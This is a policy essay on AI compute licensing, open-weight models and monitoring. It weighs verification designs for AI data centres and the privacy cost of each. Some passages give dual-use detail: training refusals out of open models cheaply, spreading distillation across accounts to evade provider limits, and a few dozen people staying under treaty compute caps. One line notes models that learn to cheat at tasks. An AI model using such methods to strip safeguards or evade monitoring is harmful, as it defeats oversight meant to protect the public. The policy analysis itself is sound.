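Identity checks cost a small provider a larger share of its revenue, because it needs trained staff and reliable procedures even if it has few customers. Suppose the work takes three employees at $150,000 a year each. A provider that rents out 10,000 H100s for 70% of the time, at $2 an hour each, earns about $123 million a year and would spend 0.4% of that on the three employees. A provider with 500 H100s earns about $6 million and would spend 7%. The larger provider would probably need more staff than the smaller one, but not twenty times as many.

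This matters because many providers are small. The i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), another response to the proposed rule, describes most of the group's members as small or medium-sized businesses. The membership includes web hosts and domain registries as well as cloud companies.

A high threshold would spare most small providers. At 40% of full speed, 500 H100s would need about sixteen years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so a provider of that size would have no frontier customers to investigate. Egan and Heim expect the burden to fall on companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which can afford it. But if small providers keep no records, regulators can't count the compute they supply to a customer who also rents from others. A reasonable compromise would be to exempt small providers from full identity checks and require only a short notice when one customer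 rents, say, more than 200 H100s for a month.

Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information among themselves to find customers that use several providers. American competition law may restrict this, so they ask the authorities for guidance or Congress for legal protection. They note that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced in 2014 that companies could share information about cyber threats without raising competition concerns if they did it properly. But a warning about a computer virus reveals much less about a company's business than a record of how much compute its customer is buying.

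The customer may also compete with the companies that receive the record. Google and Microsoft both sell compute and develop AI, and they could infer from a sudden order for 40,000 chips that a rival was about to train a new model. The provider that took the order already has this information, but sharing the record would give it to the others. Egan and Heim suggest a technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their customer lists without showing each other the rest. This protects customers who use only one provider, but somebody still has to add up the compute bought by customers who use more than one. It would be safer for an independent body that doesn't develop AI to do this than for Google and Microsoft to compare their customers' orders.

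## Whether licensing can restrain open-weight models

Customer checks do not work on a model whose developer has published its weights, because anyone with a copy can run it on their own hardware without opening an account. A government might want compute licensing to recall published weights, stop people from running them, stop people from adapting them, or stop developers from training new models to give away. Licensing cannot recall published weights, and the only one of these aims it could achieve fairly well is stopping the training of new open-weight models.

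### Getting published weights back

A licence covers hardware, but published weights are a file that people can copy. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, hosts more than 200,000 text-generating models. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, so a good new model spreads quickly. A government could order Hugging Face to remove a model, but this would not delete the copies people already had. A trillion-parameter model can be stored in about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over an hour to download on a one-gigabit connection.

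The main proposals don't try to recall models that have already been released. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander says that Plan A would not hunt for existing open-weight models. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have governments act before a dangerous model exists. Once someone could cause a catastrophe just by running a finished model, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which the drafters expect would require more invasive measures.

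One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement wants to ban all new models but would let people keep using the old ones. He thinks models already in wide use probably won't cause a loss of human control. He may well be right about today's models, but if a government turned out to be wrong about a later one, it could not undo the release.

### Running a model on one server

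Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, but users can compress it to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, so at 4 bits each it would take up about 500 GB. An ordinary server with eight H100s, each with 80 GB of memory, has 640 GB, which leaves about 140 GB for the text the model is processing. Actual files are often somewhat larger than 500 GB, because developers keep the most sensitive parameters at higher precision.

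The server's eight chips have a TPP of 128,000, about 1% of the 12 million that triggers the November export rule. Even the MIRI treaty would allow the server to stay outside monitored facilities, because the treaty's limit is 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so eight would cost about $250,000. Renting eight at $2 an hour each would cost about $2,700 a week, and the order would not look unusual to a cloud provider.

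Smaller models don't need data-centre chips. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it runs on a good gaming card. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* recommends that BIS keep treating gaming cards differently from data-centre chips for now, because nobody has proposed a technical definition that chip designers could not get around.

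Serving the public takes far more hardware. AI companies measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, estimates that Google had about 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. That is about 60 tokens a second per chip. Many of Google's chips were doing other work, such as training, so a chip dedicated to serving one model could perhaps process ten times as many. The table uses both rates and assumes that a user needs 10,000 tokens a day, and that an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) needs 50 a second around the clock.

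| Use | H100s at 60 tokens a second | H100s at 600 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents | 8 | 1 |
| 1,000 agents | 830 | 83 |
| 1 million users | 1,900 | 190 |
| 100 million users | 190,000 | 19,000 |
| 1 million agents | 830,000 | 83,000 |

On these assumptions, the export rule's limit of 750 H100s would be enough for 400,000 to 4 million users, or for 900 to 9,000 agents. Licensing can therefore restrain a company that offers an open model to the public, or a government that wants a large workforce of agents, but not a small group running ten to a hundred agents on one server. This makes it useful against harms that depend on volume, such as flooding a country with personalised fraud, though it does nothing to stop someone who needs only a few good answers from a model.

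Governments could also require licensed data centres to run only approved models, and Plan A includes a list of approved models for its inference data centres. Large commercial users would then lose access to any open model that officials rejected, while people with their own servers could still run it.

### Adapting a model after its release

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a weapon. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals out again. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so training a trillion-parameter model on 10,000 sample answers of 1,000 tokens each takes:

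6 x 10^12 parameters x 10^7 tokens = 6 x 10^19 FLOP

The same eight-chip server, at 40% of full speed, would finish in about five hours. The job can fit in the available memory through a common shortcut, leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. Many large open models use only some of their parameters for each token, which cuts the time further.

No proposed threshold is nearly this low. The MIRI treaty would require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, which is over 160 times as much. That limit would let the owner train the model on 1.7 billion tokens, the length of more than 10,000 books, without approval. A lower limit would hardly help, because to enforce it officials would have to know what was happening on individual servers.

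Cheap retraining also undermines safety tests done before release. A commenter under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* imagines two equally capable models, one closed with a fully audited training run and one with open weights. If terrorists retrain the open one, the auditors' findings about the original may no longer hold. Testers can partly address this by removing the model's refusals themselves and measuring what it can then do, but they have to do this while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

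### Training on a stronger model's answers

A developer can also improve an open model by distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions, keeping the good answers and training the open model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret can still lose some of its advantage.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the technique openly in January 2025. It further trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 samples, most of them written by its own large model, R1. If each sample averaged 5,000 tokens, the total was 4 billion tokens, and training a model of 32 billion parameters on them took about 8 x 10^20 FLOP. Eight H100s could do that in three days. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of 4 x 10^24 FLOP for R1, roughly 5,000 times as much. The smaller models did not match R1 at everything, and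 their original training had already used a lot of compute, but the extra step took very little compute for what it added.

A compute licence can do almost nothing to stop a developer from training a model on the output of a rival's chatbot. Training takes the same number of operations whether the text came from the chatbot or from a library, and a compute provider that monitors only power use and network traffic can't tell the difference. The company that runs the stronger model is better placed to stop the copying. It can limit how much text each customer gets, hide the model's reasoning and show only its answer, or look for groups of accounts that ask similar questions. But a determined copier can spread the work across many accounts. Collecting 4 billion tokens through 1,000 accounts over 100 days takes 40,000 tokens a day per account, which would be normal for a programmer.

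Distillation needs a good model to start from. If governments stopped the release of new open models, people outside the licensed companies would have to keep improving old ones, and the gains would probably shrink as the old models fell further behind the stronger models they were trained to imitate.

### Refusing permission to train new models

Frontier training runs need thousands of chips in one place, so a regulator that licensed those chips could refuse a run, or allow it on condition that the developer kept the weights private. But the licensing threshold would have to be low. Scher and colleagues also estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released with open weights, took 5 x 10^24 FLOP. Both that model and R1 fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and far below the American threshold of 10^26 from 2023, though the MIRI treaty's cap of 10^24 would have forbidden both. About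 1,300 H100s could train R1 in ninety days, and 1,600 could train gpt-oss-120B. A Chinese company that rented just under 750 H100s abroad, below the November trigger, could complete a run of R1's size in about five months.

The regulator would also need jurisdiction over the companies that release the models. Alexander notes that most open-weight models are Chinese. He expects that an American ban on hosting them would not be very effective, but that a Chinese ban on producing them would be. The United States can make them harder to produce by withholding chips, but only the Chinese government can order Chinese companies to keep their weights private.

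Alexander also thinks companies may stop releasing open models even without a ban. The newest ones cost more than $100 million to train. If a leading model costs $10 billion in 2030, few companies will want to give one away, and he sees growing scepticism about the practice inside the Chinese government. This is plausible for the most advanced models, but less so for models a year or two behind. Falling training costs would let many more developers afford those, and some developers gain from giving models away. A chipmaker, for instance, sells more chips when more people run their own models.

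### Training across many sites

A developer who couldn't get a licence for a large data centre might try to train a model on many smaller ones. Large companies are already interested in spreading training across sites, but they want to do it to get enough power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains that they could build several data centres near power stations with a few hundred megawatts to spare and run them as one cluster. These sites would still need licences, because each is enormous and one company owns them all.

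A group of strangers who pool their computers over the internet would be harder to regulate. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) identifies slow connections as the main technical problem. Usually, each machine trains on its own share of the data, then exchanges corrections to the weights with the others before continuing. At a home connection's upload speed of about 60 megabits a second, these exchanges alone would make training DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, take about 5,000 years.

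Researchers have found ways to reduce how much the machines need to communicate during training. Each machine can take up to 500 steps before exchanging anything, with only a small loss of quality. The machines can also round off their corrections to send less data. The loss grows with the number of separate groups of machines. Going from one group to eight is like having a third less compute, and Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need about six times the compute of a single data centre for the same result. It still considers a frontier-sized run over the internet technically feasible.

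Finding enough hardware is more difficult. By the end of 2025, the largest training runs distributed across multiple locations had used between 6 x 10^22 and 6 x 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. Alexander cites this 0.1% figure and points out that even the run behind it used proper AI chips, only in different places.

The compute used in training runs distributed over the internet has been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend will last that long and thinks internet runs are unlikely to catch up this decade. For comparison, it cites Folding@home, a network of volunteers' computers that simulated proteins. At its peak, the network could have completed a run of 2 x 10^25 FLOP, about the scale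 of GPT-4, in a hundred days. It also cites the Bitcoin network, which represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same amount spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 x 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and nobody has shown that training an open model would pay them nearly as well.

Gathering enough ordinary phones and computers would be no easier. Plan A estimates that one frontier training run would need 5 to 10% of the world's total, though that share would fall if training became more efficient.

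Newer runs have not changed this picture much. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that a network of independently owned computers trained a 72-billion-parameter model early in 2026. In June Pluralis, a company that develops these methods, ran training for an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of different graphics chips, including gaming cards. The article's title overstates these results, because a record number of parameters is not a record amount of compute, and 8 billion parameters is small. But the gaming cards matter for licensing because most proposals exempt them.

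Training over the internet threatens low thresholds much more than high ones. The largest such run of 2025 had already used more than half of the MIRI treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP, and at twentyfold annual growth a successor would have passed the cap early in 2026. Twenty people with 16 unmonitored H100s each could reach the cap in ninety days if no compute were lost to slow connections. With losses on the scale Epoch AI describes, it would take about forty people. Either group would be breaking the treaty. A project that recruits volunteers in public is easy to find, so the likelier offenders are a few dozen people who already trust each other.

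Scher and colleagues recognize that if training keeps getting more efficient, ordinary computers will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They don't know whether anyone could monitor home computers, and they think doing so would be wrong anyway. They would restrict AI research instead, which raises its own liberty problems.

### What a delay is worth to defenders

Open models trail the best closed ones, and estimates of the gap are informal. Alexander wrote in July 2026 that open models would match Claude Fable and Mythos, two of Anthropic's most capable models, in 6 to 12 months if trends held. 1a3orn put the American lead over China at perhaps eight months, and Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if the United States paused. The last two estimates compare countries and are relevant here only because so many open models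 are Chinese. *Beyond the Binary* reports that DeepSeek narrowed the gap but Meta's Llama 4 disappointed.

The delay between closed and open models gives officials a warning. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's office for telecommunications policy, considers closed models' abilities a good indication of what open models will later be able to do. If a closed model can break into a bank's computers, the government should expect an open one to follow. Alexander recounts that the US government temporarily banned Fable because it could help with hacking and terrorism, and allowed its return once Anthropic promised more safeguards. Anthropic itself kept Mythos from the public. Neither measure would work for an open model of the same ability, which he estimates would arrive between January and July 2027.

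How much defenders gain depends on how quickly they can act. Suppose open models trail closed ones by eight months, and a software company uses a new closed model to find a serious flaw and issue a repair within three months. A hospital that installs the repair at once is protected five months before attackers get an equally good open model. A hospital that updates its computers once a year might not install it until month fifteen, which would leave it exposed to those attackers for seven months. Defenders also need early access to the closed model, and while a company withholds it from the public, only the organisations it chooses can use it to prepare.

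Eight months helps much less against biological attacks, because human bodies cannot be patched like software, and laboratories and governments need years to prepare. A licensing scheme that prevented new open models for several years would therefore do more for biological defence than for the security of well-run computer systems.

### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open weights dispute that keeping models closed makes people safer. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) in August argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. With open models, many teams can look for flaws and repair them. A small bank or a foreign hospital can start using an open model at once, whereas access to a closed model depends on an American company's approval, and perhaps on the US government's.

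The letter also says that closed models are not inherently safe, because thieves can steal them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, the letter warns that relying on a few models creates single points of failure and weakens competition. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which contains much the same text, opposes prohibiting open weights as a response to their risks.

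Open weights also address the liberty objections to licensing better than any promise from a regulator. Someone who runs a model on their own server reveals nothing to a provider, and no official can cut them off by revoking an account. A newspaper in a country with a hostile government can keep using its model as long as it has its computer. Researchers can study the model's internals without asking the developer, and a firm can adapt it to a language or trade that large companies neglect. *Beyond the Binary* finds few studies of the economic value of open models. It cites an estimate that open science in general adds €65 to 95 billion a year to the EU's economy, which suggests that the benefit of open models could be large but doesn't measure it.

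Microsoft and Nvidia have a commercial interest in open models, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run them and Microsoft rents out servers to run them on. Their argument is still a good one for cybersecurity, where finding a flaw is most of the work of repairing it. It is weaker where attack is easier than defence. For example, publishing a model that could design a biological virus would help a few murderers more than it would help the world's hospitals. The point about theft also supports both sides, since a stolen model is dangerous for the same reason as a published one: someone else can run it without the developer's safeguards.

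A reasonable middle course is to publish most models and hold back the few whose tests show a serious danger that defenders can't yet counter. *Beyond the Binary* likewise argues against treating the choice as simply open or closed. The middle course requires tests before release and someone with the power to act on the results, but not a licence for every cluster.

### Plan A's ban and its substitute

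Plan A proposes a stricter rule, under which the United States and China would stop letting large companies train new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander says this would be a real loss of freedom but would involve no surveillance, because there would be no new models to search computers for.

In exchange, companies would have to publish the research behind their models. The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for preferring this to published weights. One is that people value open software mainly because they can check it. A model's weights are numbers that nobody can read, but its training code and data would show whether the developer had built in a hidden purpose. The other is that published weights are easier to misuse, because removing refusals from a finished model takes far less compute than training a new model from published code.

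In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes a form of openness in which, roughly speaking, everyone could see what an AI company's own researchers see and run any experiment they can run, including experiments that retrain a model. Outsiders could then study a model closely without having a copy.

Krier considers it misleading to present such a plan as more open than the present situation when it bans open weights. He adds that compute has become more important relative to algorithms, so published algorithms are worth less to the public than they sound. He is right that published research serves different people than open weights do. Published research protects companies and countries from dependence on one supplier, but it gives an individual almost nothing to run. Someone with eight H100s can run a model whose weights are published, but to train a 10^26 FLOP model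 from published research they would need about 32,000 H100s for ninety days and, under Plan A, a licence for those chips.

Some readers of the exchange also doubted the claim about checking. One said he would rather have the weights than the code and data for auditing a model today, because more existing techniques work on weights. He worried about models that learn to cheat at tasks, which large companies already try to detect in their own data and often miss. Another noted that developers increasingly train models by rewarding success at tasks, and that the code doesn't show what habits a model picked up in training. One of Plan A's authors conceded that most of the training data would stay in a closed database, so outsiders could examine it only with the help of AI systems. Cotra's description suggests that outsiders could still test the model itself, which would partly answer this objection.

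The more serious worry, which Alexander shares, is that governments would adopt the ban without the publication. A commenter on 1a3orn's critique expects this because any plan that spreads power has a nearly identical version that keeps power with the people who carry it out, and they decide which version to adopt. The US and Chinese governments would both find it convenient to have no new open models, but neither would gain much from helping dozens of foreign companies catch up. The commenter thinks only a very attentive public could force them to keep the safeguards, and he is deeply pessimistic about getting one.

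Kokotajlo, replying to 1a3orn for the AI Futures Project, wrote that Plan A "would still work OK without the open-weights ban" and would be better than the alternatives so far. He also asked whether the danger of a more authoritarian version wasn't an objection to every other plan too. It is, but the objection is stronger against a plan under which governments would build the machinery that such a version would use.

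His concession is easier to accept for the early years of the deal than for the later ones. By the mid-2030s, the permitted models would be about as capable as the best human experts. If a company published the weights of one, anybody with a suitable server could remove its refusals, and every secret project would get a model that might otherwise have taken it years to build. The published research would help such projects too, but they would still have to find the chips to use it.

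Another of the plan's authors has said that full publication of research isn't essential to Plan A either. The two concessions make it harder to hold a government to the exchange, since the government could keep the ban, drop publication and still claim to be following a version that the authors accept. The deal could instead make the ban lapse in any country that stopped enforcing publication. That would at least give companies and citizens a rule to cite, though the same two governments would have to agree to it.

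1a3orn objects to the ban mainly because anyone who wanted an up-to-date model would then have to run it in a data centre that governments could monitor. The owner of a private server could keep using a model from 2029 without being watched, but the model would fall further behind every time the two governments raised the ceiling.

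## What monitoring would reveal, and whether it can be limited by design

Governments could monitor a data centre without reading what people type into its AI models. An inspector might only count the chips, or might copy every question and answer they process. Supporters and critics of Plan A often have different kinds of monitoring in mind. The table lists six kinds, roughly from least to most intrusive. Each entry assumes that an official has only the information from that kind of monitoring.

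| Method | What an official could learn about a company | What an official could learn about an individual user |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many chips it owns, where they are, and roughly how large a model it could train | Nothing, unless the person owns AI chips |
| Customer record | Who owns it, how much compute it rents, when, and how it pays | Identity, payment and login details of people who rent chips; nothing about people who only use a chatbot |
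| Power and usage data | When it is training a model and how busy its services are | Almost nothing on a shared service; working hours, if one person rents the whole machine |
| Attestation | Which programs and models its chips run | Nothing about the conversation, if the chip reports only the program |
| Network tap | Amount and timing of traffic if the tap sends out only hashes; trade secrets and customers' data if it sends readable copies | Nothing directly from hashes; every question and answer from readable copies |
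| Stored prompts and answers | Plans, code, legal problems and unreleased products | Illnesses, politics, money and relationships, possibly over many years |

Even the milder methods could expose companies' commercial secrets. An official who saw a large cluster finish months of steady training could guess that a new model was coming, which investors and rivals would pay to know. A registry or a power meter poses little risk to people who only use a chatbot.

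The risk a network tap poses to that person depends on where the tap is and what it does with its copy of the data. Text is normally encrypted between a user's browser and the AI company, so a tap outside the building would collect unreadable data. The company has to decrypt the text before a model can process it, so a tap close to the chips could collect readable text. That text might not include the account holder's name, but people who ask for advice often mention their employer, town or children.

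A government could afford to store all the tokens that AI services process. Google reported processing 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025. At four bytes each, a month's tokens would take up about 2 petabytes, which fits on a hundred large hard drives.

### The argument that Plan A would make AI traffic readable

1a3orn objects to Plan A's taps because, on 1a3orn's reading, they would give governments physical access to nearly all AI use as plain text, making it technically trivial to spy on anything that passed through an AI model. Plan A also predicts that almost the whole economy will run on AI. Entrepreneurs would ask models for business advice, engineers would design products with them, and politicians would use them to plan campaigns. 1a3orn compares the taps to giving the government access to every file on a person's computer, and asks whether any oversight that universal has ever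 been justified.

One participant in the discussion gave much the same answer that Krier received, that the American government can already, in theory, see what happens in data centres. On this view, Plan A takes away only the models people run on their own machines, which few people use. Another participant pointed out that officials now have to request the records from a company and give a reason. A dishonest official would have to lie to the company, whereas a tap would supply the data without the company's involvement. This seems the better argument, because a company can refuse a request, go to court or tell a journalist.

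1a3orn also thinks private options protect people who never use them. If many ordinary people use strong encryption, for example, the government can't treat its use as a sign of guilt, and anyone who comes under suspicion can switch to it. Open-weight models do something similar for AI, since a medium-sized firm can run one on its own servers, and a customer can choose a provider that specialises in privacy. 1a3orn admits that governments will probably restrict such models even without Plan A, but doesn't see that as a reason to stop opposing the plan.

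### How much AI use would be private

Plan A's main protection for users is zero data retention, under which providers do not store questions or answers. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander says only Plan A would free people from AI companies reviewing their chats. But 1a3orn reports that the plan caps consumer inference with zero retention at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A further 100 million could run with probabilistic retention, which presumably means providers keep a random share of conversations, and 100 billion could run with no such protection.

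The shares depend on how many chips exist, so the table gives them for three totals, assuming that the private uses are filled first.

| Retention rule | Ceiling (H100-equivalents) | Share if all three ceilings are full | Share of 5 billion | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.05% |
| Probabilistic retention | 100 million | 0.1% | 2% | 50% |
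| No protection | 100 billion | 99.9% | 98% | 50% |

The smallest total is Plan A's figure for the whole world at the start of 2029. The middle total is an American cap for 2032. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a forum commentary, quotes this cap from the scenario, along with a limit of fourfold annual growth in production. If the cap also grew fourfold each year, the United States alone would pass 100 billion in 2035. The ceilings are therefore consistent with the scenario's numbers for the mid-2030s, but the 99.9% figure does not apply to its early years, when up to half of all AI hardware could have some protection.

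Even the full ceilings would protect hardly any of the work people do with AI, including the work of a newspaper or an opposition party, though they would protect simple personal questions fairly well. At the serving rates used earlier for open-weight models, 100,000 H100s could answer 50 to 500 million people who each need 10,000 tokens a day, for example to ask about a rash or a divorce. The same chips could run only about 120,000 to 1.2 million AI agents around the clock, which is very few for a world economy that depends on them. 1a3orn adds that only comparatively weak models would qualify for zero retention.

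Probabilistic retention would expose much more. If providers kept a random 1% of conversations, someone who had ten a week would have about five on file after a year and could not know which ones.

### Privacy rules that governments could drop

Kokotajlo, replying for the AI Futures Project, did not dispute these figures. He argued that surveillance would be worse under nearly all the other plans his team has compared, because Plan A would leave more companies in more countries with frontier AI and would keep the public better informed. He also said Plan A would still work with "a much larger fraction" of inference under zero retention. This is an important concession because it means the deal does not need the low ceiling. He did not say how much larger the fraction could be, or which checks governments would have to give up.

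Having more companies helps users only if some of them may offer more privacy than others. One defender of the plan expects companies to compete on privacy, because a shared ceiling would stop them from competing by building much more capable models. The defender adds that European governments would want to process state secrets without being spied on by each other, and might set up joint audits that could also benefit private customers. 1a3orn, who would sooner rely on start-ups, doubts that governments would share such a service with foreigners. Competition over privacy seems likely under a shared ceiling, but the limit on zero retention would restrict how much privacy companies could sell.

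1a3orn's more worrying point is that a government could drop zero retention and keep the rest of the deal. Plan A discourages each power from leaving the deal by letting the other destroy its compute, but it has no comparable penalty for a government that starts recording its own citizens. China would lose nothing if the United States did this, and might do the same, so 1a3orn says Plan A offers "a hope, which is not a plan".

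The taps would remain in place even if the rules were removed. Installing them in every large data centre would take years, but a secret order could end zero retention in an afternoon. A promise not to store data therefore offers much weaker protection than equipment that cannot collect it, and several research groups are trying to design such equipment.

### Six ways to check, and what each exposes

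*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., July 2025) describes six largely independent ways, or "layers", to check compliance with rules on AI. Most of its authors work at RAND, an American research organisation. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips' owner has described the declared work accurately and is not doing any other work on the same chips or on hidden ones. The table lists the six layers and what each implies for privacy.

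| Layer | What it could expose | Who has to be trustworthy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Which programs ran, plus any activity the rules make the chip log | The chip's designer, manufacturer and suppliers | Simple versions are common; versions that can withstand a hostile state may need new chips |
| Network taps | All traffic, unless the device can send out only hashes | Whoever builds, installs and guards the taps | Needs new designs and testing |
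| Sensors such as power meters | When and how hard the chips work | Whoever builds and installs the sensors | Needs new sensors and better ways to interpret them |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever an employee decides to report | Employees, who must be willing to report their employer | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Whatever staff know, including trade secrets | Interviewers, and staff who might lie | Could start soon |
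| National intelligence | Whatever spies can obtain | The spies' own government | Exists already |

The layers that could start soonest are also the hardest to limit by design. Engineers can build a tap that sends out only hashes, but no design can make an employee who reports a forbidden training run forget what else they know. Baker and colleagues do suggest narrow rules for what whistleblowers may report, and warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors.

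They also define confidentiality mainly as protecting models, data and code from theft. A government wants this protection before it lets a rival's inspectors into a data centre. A user who worries about their own government needs a different kind of protection, which a system that prevents theft may not provide.

### Proving which program ran

Attestation could support a simple check of whether a data centre is running a permitted program. As a chip starts up, it computes a hash of its software and signs the hash with its secret key. If the hash matches that of a permitted program, the inspector knows what is running without having seen any prompts. Confidential computing, which some cloud providers already sell, also hides the data from the operator by sealing off the chip's working memory. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, related methods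 could also support checks on a developer's training data and techniques, which would reveal more about the company but still nothing about its users.

All this depends on trusting the chip. China would have to believe that Nvidia had not given its keys to the American government, and the United States would have to believe the same about Huawei and the Chinese government. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, Cankaya thinks neither would. Researchers have sabotaged a chip during manufacture by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, and the change was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

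This problem is much smaller inside one country, because an American regulator checking an American company could probably trust Nvidia. Attestation is therefore closer to being usable for a domestic licence than for Plan A.

Attestation also proves that a program is permitted, whatever the program does. If officials approved only chatbots that forwarded suspicious conversations to the police, attestation would prove that every data centre was forwarding them. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues that inspection by software is safer than inspection by people, because everyone involved can read the code and confirm that it keeps and sends only what the job requires. This is an advantage, but only for users who can see the code or have a representative who can.

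### Re-running a random sample in a sealed room

A different approach avoids trusting the AI chips at all. Inspectors would record a fingerprint of everything that enters and leaves a group of chips, then make the operator account for a random part of it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose the taps for such checks, and Cankaya's working paper fits them into a complete system:

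1. Glass splitters copy the light in every cable that connects the chips to the outside. A simple device turns the copied traffic into hashes without interpreting it.
2. The device sends the hashes to the inspector. The operator receives the same signal, recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, and so confirms that nothing else left the building.
3. The operator keeps the readable traffic, or enough information to reproduce it.
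4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre. If it has altered the data, the hashes will not match.
5. In the room, at least three separate sets of computers repeat the work and compare results. The operator trusts one set, the inspector another and a third party the last. A verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

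If everything is in order, the verdict might contain only the hashes the inspector asked about. Both sides would still have to examine some equipment together, but only parts that do no computing, such as the splitters and the devices that force light to travel one way. A technician can check with a microscope that a splitter is just two strands of glass fused together.

Repeating the work exactly is hard because computers round off after each step of a long sum. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, which can change a model's next word. The operator would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights and software, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has reproduced the original rounding in software for Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, though the program is slow.

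The room can be small because, as with missing chips, about 3,000 random checks are enough to expose a 0.1% rate of violations with 95% confidence. Suppose a data centre handles a billion requests a day and inspectors check 3,000 of them. If a person sends twenty requests a day, there is about a 2% chance that the inspectors' computers will open any of them in a year. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of computations a day across all sites. If a million of those came from this data centre each day, the inspectors' computers would open about seven of that person's requests a year.

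### What still gets out

Information can leak even from a sealed room. An inspector's computer could be programmed to give a wrong result, which would block the verdict. The blocked verdict would send the computer's owner one bit of information, a yes or a no, so Cankaya would limit how many faults each side may have. A machine might also signal through radio waves, sound or the power line. Cutting such signals to below kilobits per second is far easier than eliminating them.

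At one kilobit per second, copying a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter would take about 250 years, but copying a 1,000-word conversation would take less than a minute. A leak slow enough to keep a company's weights safe could therefore still expose its customers. Cankaya recognises this and wants much stricter protection for the sealed room than for the rest of the data centre. Even a few bits leaked from that room could matter, since one bit is enough to reveal whether a certain dissident used a certain phrase.

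A failed check could expose more information. The cause might be cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray, so the two sides would need an agreed procedure for disclosing progressively more until they found out which. Human investigators could end up reading an innocent user's conversation because someone else's computer malfunctioned.

The design also conflicts with zero data retention. Inspectors can check old traffic only if the operator has kept it, and Cankaya counts the ability to recheck it with better software as a strength. A treaty could reduce the conflict by having inspectors choose their samples within, say, an hour and the operator then delete the rest. But inspectors could not return to the deleted traffic when they learned of a new way to cheat.

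Cankaya's system is designed for two hostile states and treats each government and its companies as a single party. Its locks keep an American company's data from China but not from the American government, because the company holds a readable copy. If the government ordered the company to hand over that copy, the hashes would still match. The system would stop foreign inspectors from reading Americans' conversations, but 1a3orn's objection is at least as much about people's own governments.

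### Checking models and checking users

How intrusive the checks have to be depends on which rules governments want to enforce. A rule that data centres may run only approved models concerns the program being run. Inspectors can enforce it with attestation or by checking a small random sample. A sample is enough because a company that secretly trained or ran a forbidden model on a large scale would break the rule millions of times, and inspectors need to catch only one violation.

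Rules about how people use a model are different because enforcing them requires judging the content of conversations. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan relies on monitoring of inference to stop a secret project from using the best legal AI systems for its own research. Cankaya's examples of possible treaty rules include a list of forbidden uses, such as fraud and help with biological weapons. In Cankaya's system, AI "inspector agents" inside the sealed room could check conversations for these uses, and they could run any screening program that the parties agreed on. If governments later added "separatism" to the list, they would not need new equipment.

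Sampling would also work badly against rare misuse. If a secret research project sent 100,000 requests a day for ten days, checking 3,000 of a billion daily requests would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. A terrorist who asked ten questions about a virus would have only a 0.003% chance of being picked. To catch that person, a provider would have to screen every conversation as it happened. One participant in the discussion of 1a3orn's critique suggests that software could do the screening, warn users before keeping a conversation on a dangerous subject, and delete the conversation if a review found it harmless. This would be better for users than keeping everything, but somebody else would still control the settings of a filter that screened all their conversations.

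A privacy-friendly Plan A is therefore easier to imagine if it only regulates models and training runs. Governments would then have to rely on AI companies' own safeguards, the police and better defences to deal with misuse by individuals. Few governments would find that easy to accept after a serious attack.

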